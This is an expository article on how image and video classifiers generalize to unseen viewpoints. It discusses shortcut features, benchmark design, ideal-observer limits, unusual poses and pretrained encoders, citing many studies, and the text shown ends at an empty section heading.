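The Waterbirds dataset pairs photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A classifier trained on it scored 88.8% on images like those in training, but only 32.2% on its worst group of images. The birds themselves were recognisable, since a generative classifier, which learns to model the whole image for each category, reached 79.4% on its worst group. A lake can appear behind a bird photographed from the front or the side, so a new viewpoint would often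 leave this cue in place. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives a similar example of networks associating snow with wolves.

The other is CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the dataset contains very few blond men. A standard classifier scored 92.4% overall and 50.5% on its worst group. Li and colleagues explain that models trained on this data typically learn to use gender as a cue, and much of what reveals a person's gender in a photograph is visible in profile as well as from the front.

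An object that accompanies the category can have the same effect. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that used the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis. It could therefore miss a patient who has not yet been treated. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* mentions rulers placed beside malignant skin lesions. A camera could see such a ruler from almost any angle. The bottle in the action videos would have been a cue of this kind if Isik and colleagues had not put it in every clip.

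Image processing can also leave traces that predict the label. In Camelyon, a collection of tissue slides for detecting tumours, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. The standard classifier's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 78.3% at the new hospital. Li and colleagues suggest that traces of how each hospital stained or collected its samples may have helped the classifier in training and hurt it in the test, although other differences between hospitals could contribute. Changing the hospital can expose such a cue, but changing the viewpoint would not if the same laboratory or software processed every view. For example, software that stamps a watermark in the corner of every bus photograph will put it there whichever way the bus is facing. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) planted such marks and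 found that networks learned from them.

### Camera traps, where the background does change

The same kind of test works well on wildlife photographs. A camera trap is a camera fixed in one place that takes a picture when an animal passes. The background is nearly the same in all its daytime pictures, and some animals visit one camera much more often than at others. If most of the bobcats in the training set walked past the same boulder, a classifier can learn to label pictures of the boulder "bobcat".

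In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied this problem by testing classifiers at camera locations absent from training. A classifier that relied on the boulder will do worse at another location, where the boulder isn't visible. The background plays the role of the badge in the equation above. The test works because changing the camera location changes the background, which is the suspected shortcut. If several cameras film one animal in one enclosure, they may share much of the background, in which case holding one out won't expose reliance on it.

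Even with camera traps, the test exposes only cues that change with the camera. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a version of these data with ten categories and four locations. They trained 2,980 models on three of the locations and tested them on the fourth. Models that did better on new images from the three familiar cameras also tended to do better on images from the fourth, with a correlation of 0.89.

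They then searched the new camera's 6,122 images for subsets in which this relationship reversed. Using a table of which models classified which images correctly, they looked for a subset of a fixed size on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy at the familiar cameras. On about 1,000 images, or 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77, so models that scored higher at the familiar cameras tended to do worse on these images. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

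Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give daylight as an example of a misleading cue that doesn't show up in the overall score. Daylight isn't tied to a particular camera the way a boulder is. A classifier could rely on how animals look in daylight and still get most pictures from the new camera right, which would keep its average high.

A search for a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance, so the researchers checked the correlation on models they had not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Wrong labels might still explain some of it. If someone had labelled a coyote as a bobcat, better models would more often classify it correctly and be marked wrong. Automatic descriptions of the selected images included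 phrases such as "frost" and "motion blur", but the researchers did not find them reliable. The subsets are good evidence that the average hides failures, though they show less clearly which cue causes them.

### A different shortcut for each view

A classifier can also pass without any single cue that works from every side. Suppose the training set shows vehicles from 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, where 0° is the front. The classifier might learn the badge for views near the front and the operator's lettering for views near the side. At the held-out view of 45°, the badge looks roughly as it did at 30° and the lettering roughly as it did at 60°, so the two view-bound cues together cover it. The classifier does not have to estimate the angle if it responds to whichever cue is visible.

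The score then depends on how close the nearest training view is. Suppose each view has a shortcut that is 98% reliable there, and that its reliability falls by 0.8 percentage points for every degree of rotation until it reaches 50% at 60°. A classifier that follows the shortcut from the nearest training view would score as follows:

| Distance to the nearest training view | Cross-view accuracy |
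|---|---|
| 60° | 50% |
| 30° | 74% |
| 15° | 86% |
| 5° | 94% |

If the tester films from many angles and leaves out one at a time, the score can rise from 50% to 94% without the classifier learning anything more about buses. This is a particular risk with video, where neighbouring frames may be only a degree or two apart. To prevent this, the tester can leave out a whole range of angles and test in the middle of the gap, or test well outside the trained range. In this example, every training view must be at least 60° from the test view. Ding's outline-and-shadow baseline behaved much like this classifier, as it was accurate only within the range of its training cameras.

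Work on other kinds of held-out condition also suggests that success doesn't require features that hold everywhere. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found that features that stay the same across conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for success on a new one. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) presents a method that deliberately uses features that hold across only some of the training conditions. The method averaged 86.0% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. PACS tests a model on each of four picture styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches) after training on the other three. The result shows that a method that relies on partly shared features can do well on a condition it has not seen, though it doesn't show that those features were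 shortcuts.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut in place

Domain generalization is the machine-learning problem of training on some conditions and performing well on others. Its benchmarks hold out hospitals, camera locations, picture styles or years for testing. If a cross-viewpoint test can miss a model's reliance on cues that survive the change of view, these benchmarks can probably miss reliance on similar cues, and there is now a good deal of evidence that they do.

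*Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper, reported that across many models, accuracy on familiar conditions and accuracy on new ones rose together. This held for tasks including classifying satellite images, classifying camera-trap photos and estimating the poses of objects in an artificial dataset. The models could still do worse on the new conditions, but their ranking stayed much the same. Researchers often took this to mean that shortcuts that help on familiar data and hurt on new data are uncommon.

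Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects the choice of benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change between training and test data to reveal reliance on a spurious feature. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives the central requirement that the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise. When a benchmark satisfies the conditions, the strong positive relationship between the two accuracies disappears.

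In the bus example, the windows classifier scores 90% on both views and the paint classifier scores 95% on both, so their ranking is the same on front and side views. Adding the badge classifier changes the ranking, because it scores highest on front views (98%) and lowest on side views (50%). Changing the view meets the condition for the badge, whose reliability falls to chance, but not for the paint, which remains as reliable as before.

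Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined leading benchmarks, including image datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS collections. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which the researchers take as a sign that these benchmarks are misspecified for testing whether a model relies on spurious features. Only a few were well specified. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for events that change the correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

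Other researchers had made related criticisms based on how the datasets were built. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that most DomainBed datasets do not deliberately tie the environment to the label. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) observes that in standard benchmarks such as VLCS, the features that distinguish one condition from another do not correlate with the categories. A classifier gains little by using such features, so the benchmark can't show whether it would avoid them if they did predict the category.

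*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an extremely strong artificial correlation to medical data and reversed it in the test. Models trained in the ordinary way then scored worse than chance. A change of viewpoint rarely reverses a cue. More often the cue disappears, like the badge, or stays the same, like the paint.

### Objections to the analysis

One difficulty is that the relationship between the two accuracies depends on wrong training labels as well as on the shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color helps to predict the label. The researchers weakened the color correlation in the test data and varied the share of wrong labels in the training data. The two accuracies were positively correlated when few labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were. Mislabeling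 also reversed the relationship on satellite images, but stopping training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels made it positive again.

The relationship is therefore an imperfect diagnostic. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues can reply that a weakened correlation may not be weak enough to meet their condition, which would explain the positive results with few wrong labels. But they argue that a well-specified benchmark will lack accuracy on the line, and it doesn't follow that a benchmark without accuracy on the line is well specified, since it can be missing for other reasons, including noise.

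Judging a benchmark as a whole is also too coarse. The bus test is well specified for badges but badly specified for paint, and most real benchmarks are probably mixed in the same way. Later work by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues supports this, because it found subsets with a negative relationship inside benchmarks whose overall relationship was positive. These subsets could include about three quarters of the test images on chest X-rays, but only 6% on PACS.

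*NICO++* (2023) favours benchmarks in which the images look very different across conditions but their relationship to the labels changes little. By that standard, a benchmark can be good at testing whether a classifier copes with unfamiliar images even if it never makes a shortcut fail. *OoD-Bench* (2022) also distinguishes two kinds of change, and finds that methods that handle one well can be limited on the other. Calling a benchmark misspecified because it never makes a shortcut fail is fair only when someone uses it to claim that a model avoids shortcuts. Even benchmarks built to test for shortcuts often give conflicting results, according to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024).

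The most important practical objection is that a correlation that holds in every condition may not be spurious. If buses are red wherever a company will use its classifier, relying on paint does very little harm and may even improve accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that good average performance can hide serious harm in the cases where the correlation fails. In the example above, the paint classifier labels 95% of vehicles correctly but mislabels every vehicle with misleading paint. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those errors do and how long the paint will stay the same, which a cross-viewpoint test doesn't measure.

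## Failing on a new view without using a shortcut

A classifier can fail on a new view without using any shortcut. Suppose badges and paint don't distinguish the buses from the trucks in the training set, so only real differences between the vehicles predict the label. The classifier could still score 95% on front views and 60% on side views, for three likely reasons. The side view may hide the parts that distinguish a bus from a truck, the classifier may have learned those parts only as they look from the front, or the training set may have had too few views for it to learn anything more general.

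### When the image does not contain the answer

A cone with its base towards the camera looks the same as a cylinder seen from the end. In *Solving the shape ambiguity and domain gap problem using multiple-view classifiers*, de Koster (2026) calls this an uninformative view, meaning one that doesn't contain enough information to identify the shape. No amount of training would let a classifier tell the two apart from these views.

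Vision scientists describe this limit with an ideal observer, an imaginary classifier that makes the best possible use of each image. It has complete information about how common each category is and how its members look from every side. For an image x, it works out the probability of each category k and picks the most probable one:

best possible accuracy = average over images of maxₖ P(k | x)

Suppose 30% of rear views show only a plain panel that looks the same on buses and trucks and is equally common on both. If the vehicles in the other 70% are unmistakable, the best possible accuracy is 70% plus half of 30%, or 85%. A classifier that scored 95% from the front and 85% from behind would drop 10 points even though no classifier could do better on the rear views.

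A tester can calculate the ideal observer's score only when they know exactly how the images were made, for example by rendering objects and adding random noise. In *Object classification for human and ideal observers* (1995), Liu, Knill and Kersten taught people a randomly shaped object made of thick wire from 11 views, then showed them pairs of noisy views and asked which one better matched the object. People's efficiency reached 20%, which means roughly that the ideal observer could have done as well with a fifth of the information. In *2D Observers for Human 3D Object Recognition?*, Liu and Kersten add that a model that only rotates separate stored pictures within the image plane could not account for people's performance, so people had learned more than a set of pictures, although they fell well short of the ideal.

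Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing 3D objects in luminance noise*, measured efficiencies of only 3–8% relative to an ideal observer, and concluded that people's own limits held them back more than any lack of information in the images. So if people can recognise buses from the side, the images must contain the information needed, but it may still be there if people fail. The same is true of a classifier trained on the test view. Nobody can calculate the ideal observer for ordinary photographs, but the higher of the human and classifier scores gives a minimum for the accuracy the images allow.

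### Accidental and uncommon views

Some information disappears only at particular angles. A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line, but a viewer who steps to either side can see the picture again. This is an accidental view, in which the camera's exact position hides an object's three-dimensional structure.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such views using the features of nine pretrained vision networks. One of their two datasets has renderings of 8,200 household products, each from 72 directions 5° apart. For each view v, they measured how much a network's features f changed at the neighbouring views u:

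instability(v) = average over neighbours u of d(f(v), f(u))

Here d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of features point in the same direction. They counted the top 3% of views as unstable and clustered these into two groups. On inspection, one group was mostly accidental views, and the other was mostly views that are probably rare in training data, such as a mattress seen from an angle that makes it look like a closed laptop.

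A linear readout of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 90% on stable views, 74% on uncommon ones and 63% on accidental ones. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also matched CLIP's features directly to category names, without training a readout. The right name was among the five closest for 69% of stable views but only 3% of accidental ones. Since a readout of the same features got 63% of accidental views right with its first answer, missing information can't explain most of that drop. The readout may have learned that a thin line in a product catalogue is usually a painting, but an ideal observer would use that regularity too.

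The nine networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental but very little on which were uncommon. The overlap between two networks' groups (views in both, divided by views in either) averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for uncommon ones. Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain that geometry alone determines an accidental view, while an uncommon one also depends on each network's training. If several networks with different training all fail on the same view, the view itself is a more likely cause. Shared failure is only weak evidence of this, because the networks' accidental groups matched a human annotator's labels just 78% of the time on average.

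Adding a second photograph is another way to check whether the first one lacked information. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests three-dimensional reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Every model scored below 34% with one view, and all eight of the newer models improved when given more views, by 25.5 points on average. A lack of improvement would not show that the first image was sufficient, because the model might be unable to combine the views.

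### Objects in unusual poses

A classifier may have learned the right parts of an object in only one form, and so fail on a new view even when the image shows enough to identify the object. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of objects in unusual poses. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) rendered about 27,500 images of 17 objects, turning the objects around one of three axes and placing each on three backgrounds. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright, so the rendering alone was unlikely to cause failures.

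All 38 networks tested were less accurate on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned by 90°. A network trained on 300 million images had the smallest drop. The drops were much smaller on real videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, perhaps because they rarely film an object from below or upside down. Accuracy on these videos averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories.

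Other changes that come with a new view can lower accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny varied an object's size as well as its pose, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies for each change alone. If a classifier gets 80% right after a turn and 70% right after a change of size, it should get about 56% right after both. Side views of buses taken from farther away than the front views would therefore exaggerate the effect of viewpoint.

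Abbas and Deny noticed that only some errors were excusable. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, but one network mistook a cannon turned by 90° for a harp. They wrote that separating the two kinds of error would take a comparison with people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each of 147 images, which showed 51 objects without backgrounds. Some people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing. Everyone also did the task with no time limit.

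| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with no time limit almost always identified the objects correctly, so missing information explains very little of the classifiers' 32-point drop. The choice of images explains some of it, since Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the unusual poses because they had fooled another network. On the other unusual poses, the five classifiers still averaged only 80%, while people were nearly perfect.

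With 40 ms to look, people were about as accurate as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. To show this, Ollikka and colleagues measured error consistency, which counts two observers as agreeing on an image when both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 60% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images. If they do so on 76%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. For example, the classifiers labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people chose the right label. People in a hurry had more trouble with a jellyfish shaped like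 a lampshade.

Stretcher legs are part of a stretcher, so a classifier misled by them is not necessarily using a shortcut. It may have learned details of each object without learning how those details fit together when seen from other sides.

People are not always this good with unusual views. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 study, found that viewpoint significantly affected people's accuracy too. Testers should therefore measure human accuracy on the test images instead of assuming it is close to 100%.

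### Newer models and unfamiliar viewpoints

All the models in those two pose studies date from 2024 or earlier. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, September 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on a version of a clinical memory test. The model receives a picture of a landscape with four peaks or landmarks, then has to find the same place among four candidates, so chance accuracy is 25%. Lighting and surface appearance always change, and in most trials the camera also moves by 45° to 180° around the scene.

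| | Same viewpoint | New viewpoint | New viewpoint, distractors less similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human observer | 100% | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75% | 20% | 28% |

The human score shows that the images contain enough information, although only one person was tested. For the last column, Frey kept the questions and correct answers the same but made the wrong candidates differ more in layout. Gemini's 46-point gain suggests that it had some information about the layout from the new side, but that the information was not precise enough to tell similar places apart.

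At 135°, the 16 models together were right only 15% of the time. If they had only lacked information, their accuracy would have fallen no lower than about 25%, the rate for guessing among four candidates, so something in the images led them to wrong answers. Frey suggests that they may have been matching candidates to a mirror image of the studied scene, since accuracy recovered somewhat at 180°. The models' mistakes were spread almost evenly over the three wrong candidates, whereas the human observer chose the candidate with the most similar layout in 10 of 14 mistakes.

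A small drop can be misleading when a model's accuracy is already low. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, scored 30% from the same viewpoint and 29% from new ones. In *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5 lost 18.7 points, more than any other model, when the researchers turned images of robot scenes upside down. They think the weaker models were less affected because they had already been guessing or matching patterns.

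Frey's test requires matching places, which is different from naming objects. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash was already close to human accuracy at naming objects in unusual poses. But a model can recognise something from two sides without being able to work out one view from the other. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) shows this with rotated text. Many models could read both the original image and the rotated one, but were almost always wrong when they had to predict the rotated result from the original alone.

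### Too few training views

Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, varied the range of training views while keeping the number of images at about 185,000. They rendered 1,544 objects from 32 categories and trained one network on each of four ranges. The network trained on a single fixed view scored 99.3% on new images from that view and 15.6% on unseen views. Accuracy on unseen views was 28.9% when the training cameras covered 108° around the object and 62.2% when they covered 216°. A network trained on views from every direction scored 90.3%, but this is better treated as a ceiling because its training covered every direction.

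Luo and Müller rendered every object equally often in the same four virtual scenes, so the background did not predict the category. The fixed-view network dropped by 84 points even though it could not use the background as a shortcut, but markings visible only from some views could still have contributed. The benefit of training on varied views is harder to isolate because a wider range also puts the training views closer to the unseen ones, a possibility that Madan and colleagues checked in their category-view grids. Judging by the numbers of images, the same objects also seem to have appeared in training and testing, which would make 99.3% an easy score to reach.

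The training task matters as well as the range of views. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a network trained to predict depth and camera position from several images of the same scene. Each trial used two images of one object from different sides and one image of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not significant. DINOv2, the single-image network that provides VGGT's input features, scored 28.5.

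Part of that gap may come from how the models were tested, because VGGT processed two images together while DINOv2 processed each one separately. An earlier study, *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, made a closer comparison by training several kinds of network on both single-view and multi-view tasks. The multi-view networks matched objects across viewpoints much as people did, at least for objects similar to those they were trained on.

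### A robot that failed when its camera moved

Researchers sometimes treat a drop in performance on a new view as direct evidence of what a model relies on. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge how far a task has progressed. Most did worse when the view changed, and the researchers took this as a sign that many rely on "viewpoint-dependent visual similarity". In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar drop in a robot's performance as shortcut learning.

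Tang and colleagues trained policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. One camera was on the robot's wrist, and a second robot arm held another that filmed the scene. A policy trained with the scene camera fixed succeeded 85% of the time when the camera stayed in the same place and 43% when it moved. A policy trained on mixed views succeeded 86% of the time with the camera in that place and 83% when it moved. They conclude that the fixed-camera policy had memorised how the robot looks against the background from one position.

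The 83% shows that the moving images contain enough information for the task, so missing information can explain very little of the 42-point drop. But it doesn't show that the fixed-camera policy used a shortcut. Suppose that, from the fixed camera, an object 100 pixels left of centre is always 10 cm left of the arm's starting point. A policy that learns this rule has learned where the object really is, but the rule is correct for only one camera position. When the camera moves, the arm will reach for the wrong place. Tang and colleagues describe something similar when they write that the policy misjudges its own pose and positions the arm badly. Training on mixed views would fix both this problem and reliance on a memorised background.

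Other experiments by Tang and colleagues make the shortcut explanation less certain. In a task where the robot put pens in a holder, a policy trained only on moving views scored 54.8% with a moving camera. It had no fixed camera position to memorise, so a low score on this test can have a cause other than a shortcut. Tang and colleagues think that such varied images made learning difficult. A policy trained on many camera positions, with the camera still during each recording, scored 80.5% on the same test. This suggests that unfamiliar positions were a bigger obstacle than movement.

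It is also unclear how much else differed between the two policies in the main comparison. The same 43% and 83% appear in a later experiment with five types of object, with standard deviations of 16.1 and 6.0 points. Half of the mixed training set in that experiment was recordings of the pen task, with varied cameras and object positions. If these are the same results, the improvement could have come partly from the additional task or the varied positions. More data also helped in that experiment even without new views. The fixed-camera policy's score with a moving camera rose from 18% to 43% when the number of training recordings from its one camera position increased from 600 to 2,400.

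Tang and colleagues tested another suspected shortcut more directly. They trained a policy with the pen holder in a fixed position, then moved the holder by its own diameter, and success fell from 95.0% to 71.9%. The success rate of the policy trained on mixed views hardly changed, but its training data also included varied holder positions, which could explain the result even if the camera movement had no effect. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) provides stronger evidence that robot policies use other cues. When the researchers masked the target object in the camera images, success rates often stayed high, so those policies must have been using something other than the sight of the object, such as its usual location.

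### Telling the causes apart

For the bus classifier, a tester can narrow down the cause of the drop in four steps:

1. **Find the test-view ceiling.** If the ceiling is 90%, missing information can't explain the original 60%. If it is only 62%, the information may be missing, or this kind of classifier may be unable to extract it.
2. **Test people on the same images.** They should get the same cropping, resolution and answer choices as the classifier, and no time limit. If people score 95% where the ceiling is 62%, the problem lies with the classifier or its training data. If both scores are low, missing information is the most likely cause, and adding a second photograph from another angle should help.
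3. **Examine the errors.** If the classifier and people fail on the same images (a high κ), those images are probably ambiguous. Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence, because they can share weaknesses that people don't have. Errors confined to a few narrow angles suggest accidental views. A score well below chance suggests that some feature is pointing to the wrong answer.
4. **Add training views.** The total number of images should stay the same. If side views of buses are scarce, side views of other vehicles can show whether the angle itself was too unfamiliar. An improvement shows that the original range of views was too narrow, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a badge on the grille also becomes less useful when the training set includes side views.

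The last step can be more informative if the added views are diagonal, because these show both the badge and the passenger windows. A classifier that relies on the badge can keep using it after training on these views, so it may improve little on side views. A classifier that had too few examples of how the windows look from different angles should improve more. The difference is not conclusive, since training on diagonal views could also lead a badge-reliant classifier to start using the windows. The tester has to change the badge itself to find out whether it matters.

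## Testing pretrained models whose training views are unknown

Most people building a bus classifier today would start with a network such as CLIP or DINOv2, already trained on a very large collection of images, and train a linear readout on its features. A readout trained only on front views of buses and trucks might score 90% on side views, but the network itself was almost certainly trained on images that included side views, because any large collection of photographs includes buses seen from the side.

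This matters because pretraining may already have connected the two views. Front and side photographs of buses often have captions containing the word "bus", so training CLIP to match images with captions makes the features of the two views more similar. A readout fitted to the front views will then work on the side views too, but its score doesn't show whether the network could have generalized from one view to the other if pretraining hadn't included both. Ding acknowledges that the held-out views in the viewing-direction tests described earlier are "new to the readout", but that pretraining may well have included similar ones.

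Exposure to a viewpoint in pretraining doesn't guarantee a high score either. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, readouts of two pretrained models, PixArt-α and DINOv2, stayed accurate within the range of the training cameras and failed outside it. The visible top of a cylinder indicated direction consistently across the training cameras, but its appearance also changes with camera height. The readouts probably learned to rely on it, so their failure doesn't prove that the features lacked a cue that works across views. Training a new readout on the test view, as for the ceiling described earlier, would help show whether the features contain such a cue.

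### Video networks built from all five viewpoints

Tacchetti and colleagues built their own networks and reported which views they used at each stage, which makes their study an unusually clear example. They used the treadmill videos from the brain-recording study in three sets: an embedding set to build the network, a training set to train a classifier on the network's output, and a test set to measure accuracy. The actor in the test set never appeared in the other two sets.

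The study compared four networks, each with two rounds of template matching and pooling. A template is a short pattern that is compared with the video, and a pooling unit keeps only the strongest match among its inputs. In the first three networks, the second-round templates were sampled from the network's own responses to clips in the embedding set.

1. In the purely convolutional network, each final pooling unit kept the strongest match to one template anywhere in the frame.
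2. With unstructured pooling, each unit kept the strongest match among eight or nine templates chosen at random.
3. With structured pooling, each unit combined templates of one actor performing one action, taken from different viewpoints.
4. In the last network, training adjusted the templates themselves to classify the actions in the embedding set.

Structured pooling shows most directly why exposure matters. In simplified form, the response of one of its units to a clip x is:

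r(x) = max over viewpoints v of match(x, t_v)

Here t_v is the template from viewpoint v. A runner seen from the front matches the 0° template best, and a runner seen from the side matches the 90° template best. The unit's response is high both times, so a classifier trained on front views also works on side views. But without a 90° template, the unit would have to rely on the 45° and 135° templates, which might match a side view poorly.

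In the same-view experiment, Tacchetti and colleagues trained the classifier on four actors seen from the front or the side and tested it on the fifth actor from the same viewpoint. This worked with all four networks. The network with learned templates did best, but the results didn't establish a ranking among the other three. In the cross-view experiment, they trained the classifier on front views and tested it on side views, or the reverse. The network with learned templates again did best, and the one with structured pooling now beat the remaining two.

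The most informative comparison is between structured and unstructured pooling. Those two networks used the same templates and combined the same number of them per unit, so the difference must come from grouping views of the same action. The advantage of the learned templates is harder to interpret because that network also performed better within a single view.

The embedding set included all five viewpoints, so these results don't show how any of the networks would handle a viewpoint missing from it. Leaving out side views could change the ranking, because performance with structured pooling could fall the most. Including all five was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to find out which networks best matched brain recordings from people, who had similar experience.

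### An early detector with one view removed

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, encountered the same problem in object detection, where a system must find and name each object in a photograph. They used AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on PASCAL, a smaller collection with marked objects. A separate classifier for each category took the resulting features as input.

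The classifiers' training images excluded either the front or the side view of 12 categories that look very different from those two angles, such as horses. The test photographs included both views.

| Stages that lacked a view | Drop in detection score |
|---|---|
| Final classifier only (front or side) | Less than 2 points |
| Fine-tuning as well (front) | 5 points, or 8% |
| Pretraining as well | Not tested |

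Peng and colleagues called this invariance "remarkable", particularly because removing a view also roughly halved the classifiers' training data. But they acknowledged that the network was pretrained on both views and, in the first experiment, fine-tuned on both too. The larger drop in the second row suggests that some of the apparent invariance came from fine-tuning.

The drops are also smaller than they would be on the missing view alone, because the test set includes other views. If half the test objects faced the camera and detection of the others didn't change, an overall loss of 5 points would mean a loss of roughly 10 points on front views.

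Deleting front views of horses from ImageNet would not be enough to fill in the last row, because front views of cows and dogs would remain, and views of other objects can help a good deal. *Deep Learning for Single-View Instance Recognition* (2015) exploited this by pretraining a network on many views of one set of objects. The network could then recognise different objects from new viewpoints after a single training image of each.

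Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, found a similar effect across categories. They trained networks on rendered objects from 10 categories, including buses and bottles, and tested them on 10 others, including cars and chairs. Training on varied viewpoints made a network that judged whether two images showed the same object better at matching new kinds of object across viewpoints. Viewpoint was still the only kind of image change on which its accuracy did not exceed 90%, and that accuracy fell by about another 16 points on photographs of real objects. Removing only side views of buses from pretraining therefore leaves some of the relevant training data in place.

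### Current encoders on partly held-out angles

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. For most of them, nobody outside the developer knows which views the training data contained. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven foundation-model image encoders on segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to which object, without changing the encoders' weights. For each patch of a test image, the system found the 30 most similar patches in a memory of labelled images and combined their labels.

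The images came from MVImgNet, a collection of videos filmed around everyday objects. Lilova and colleagues chose 15 categories, including sofas, toy cows and broccoli, and sorted frames into seven bins from 0° to 90°. In the easiest condition, the memory held views from 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and the test views lay between them. In the hardest, it held only the 0° views. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over categories:

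| Encoder | Four views in memory | One view in memory | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

Lilova and colleagues also looked for a breaking point, which they defined as a loss of at least 10% of the 0° score from one bin to the next. Only TIPS had one, at 30°. C-RADIOv2 lost 9.7% in one step, just under the cutoff, so the distinction between those two means little. An encoder could lose 9% at each of the six steps, and more than half its score in total, without reaching a breaking point.

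The angles measure rotation from the first frame of each video, and people don't all start filming from the same side. If one person started at the front of a toy cow and another at its flank, the 0° bin contains both views. The hardest condition therefore limits the memory to one view of each object, but not necessarily to one view of each category.

The researchers suggest that the DINO family holds up well because its training, which uses no labels, teaches the model to produce similar features for altered copies of an image. This is plausible, but the encoders also differ in their training data. The scores don't show whether DINOv3 does better because its training method produces features that change less with viewpoint or because its data included more views of sofas and toy cows.

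More recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) used a game engine to render new images of three-dimensional object models from the front, back, left, right and top. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were much more robust than a standard supervised network, but they also had difficulty with views from above.

### Vision-language models

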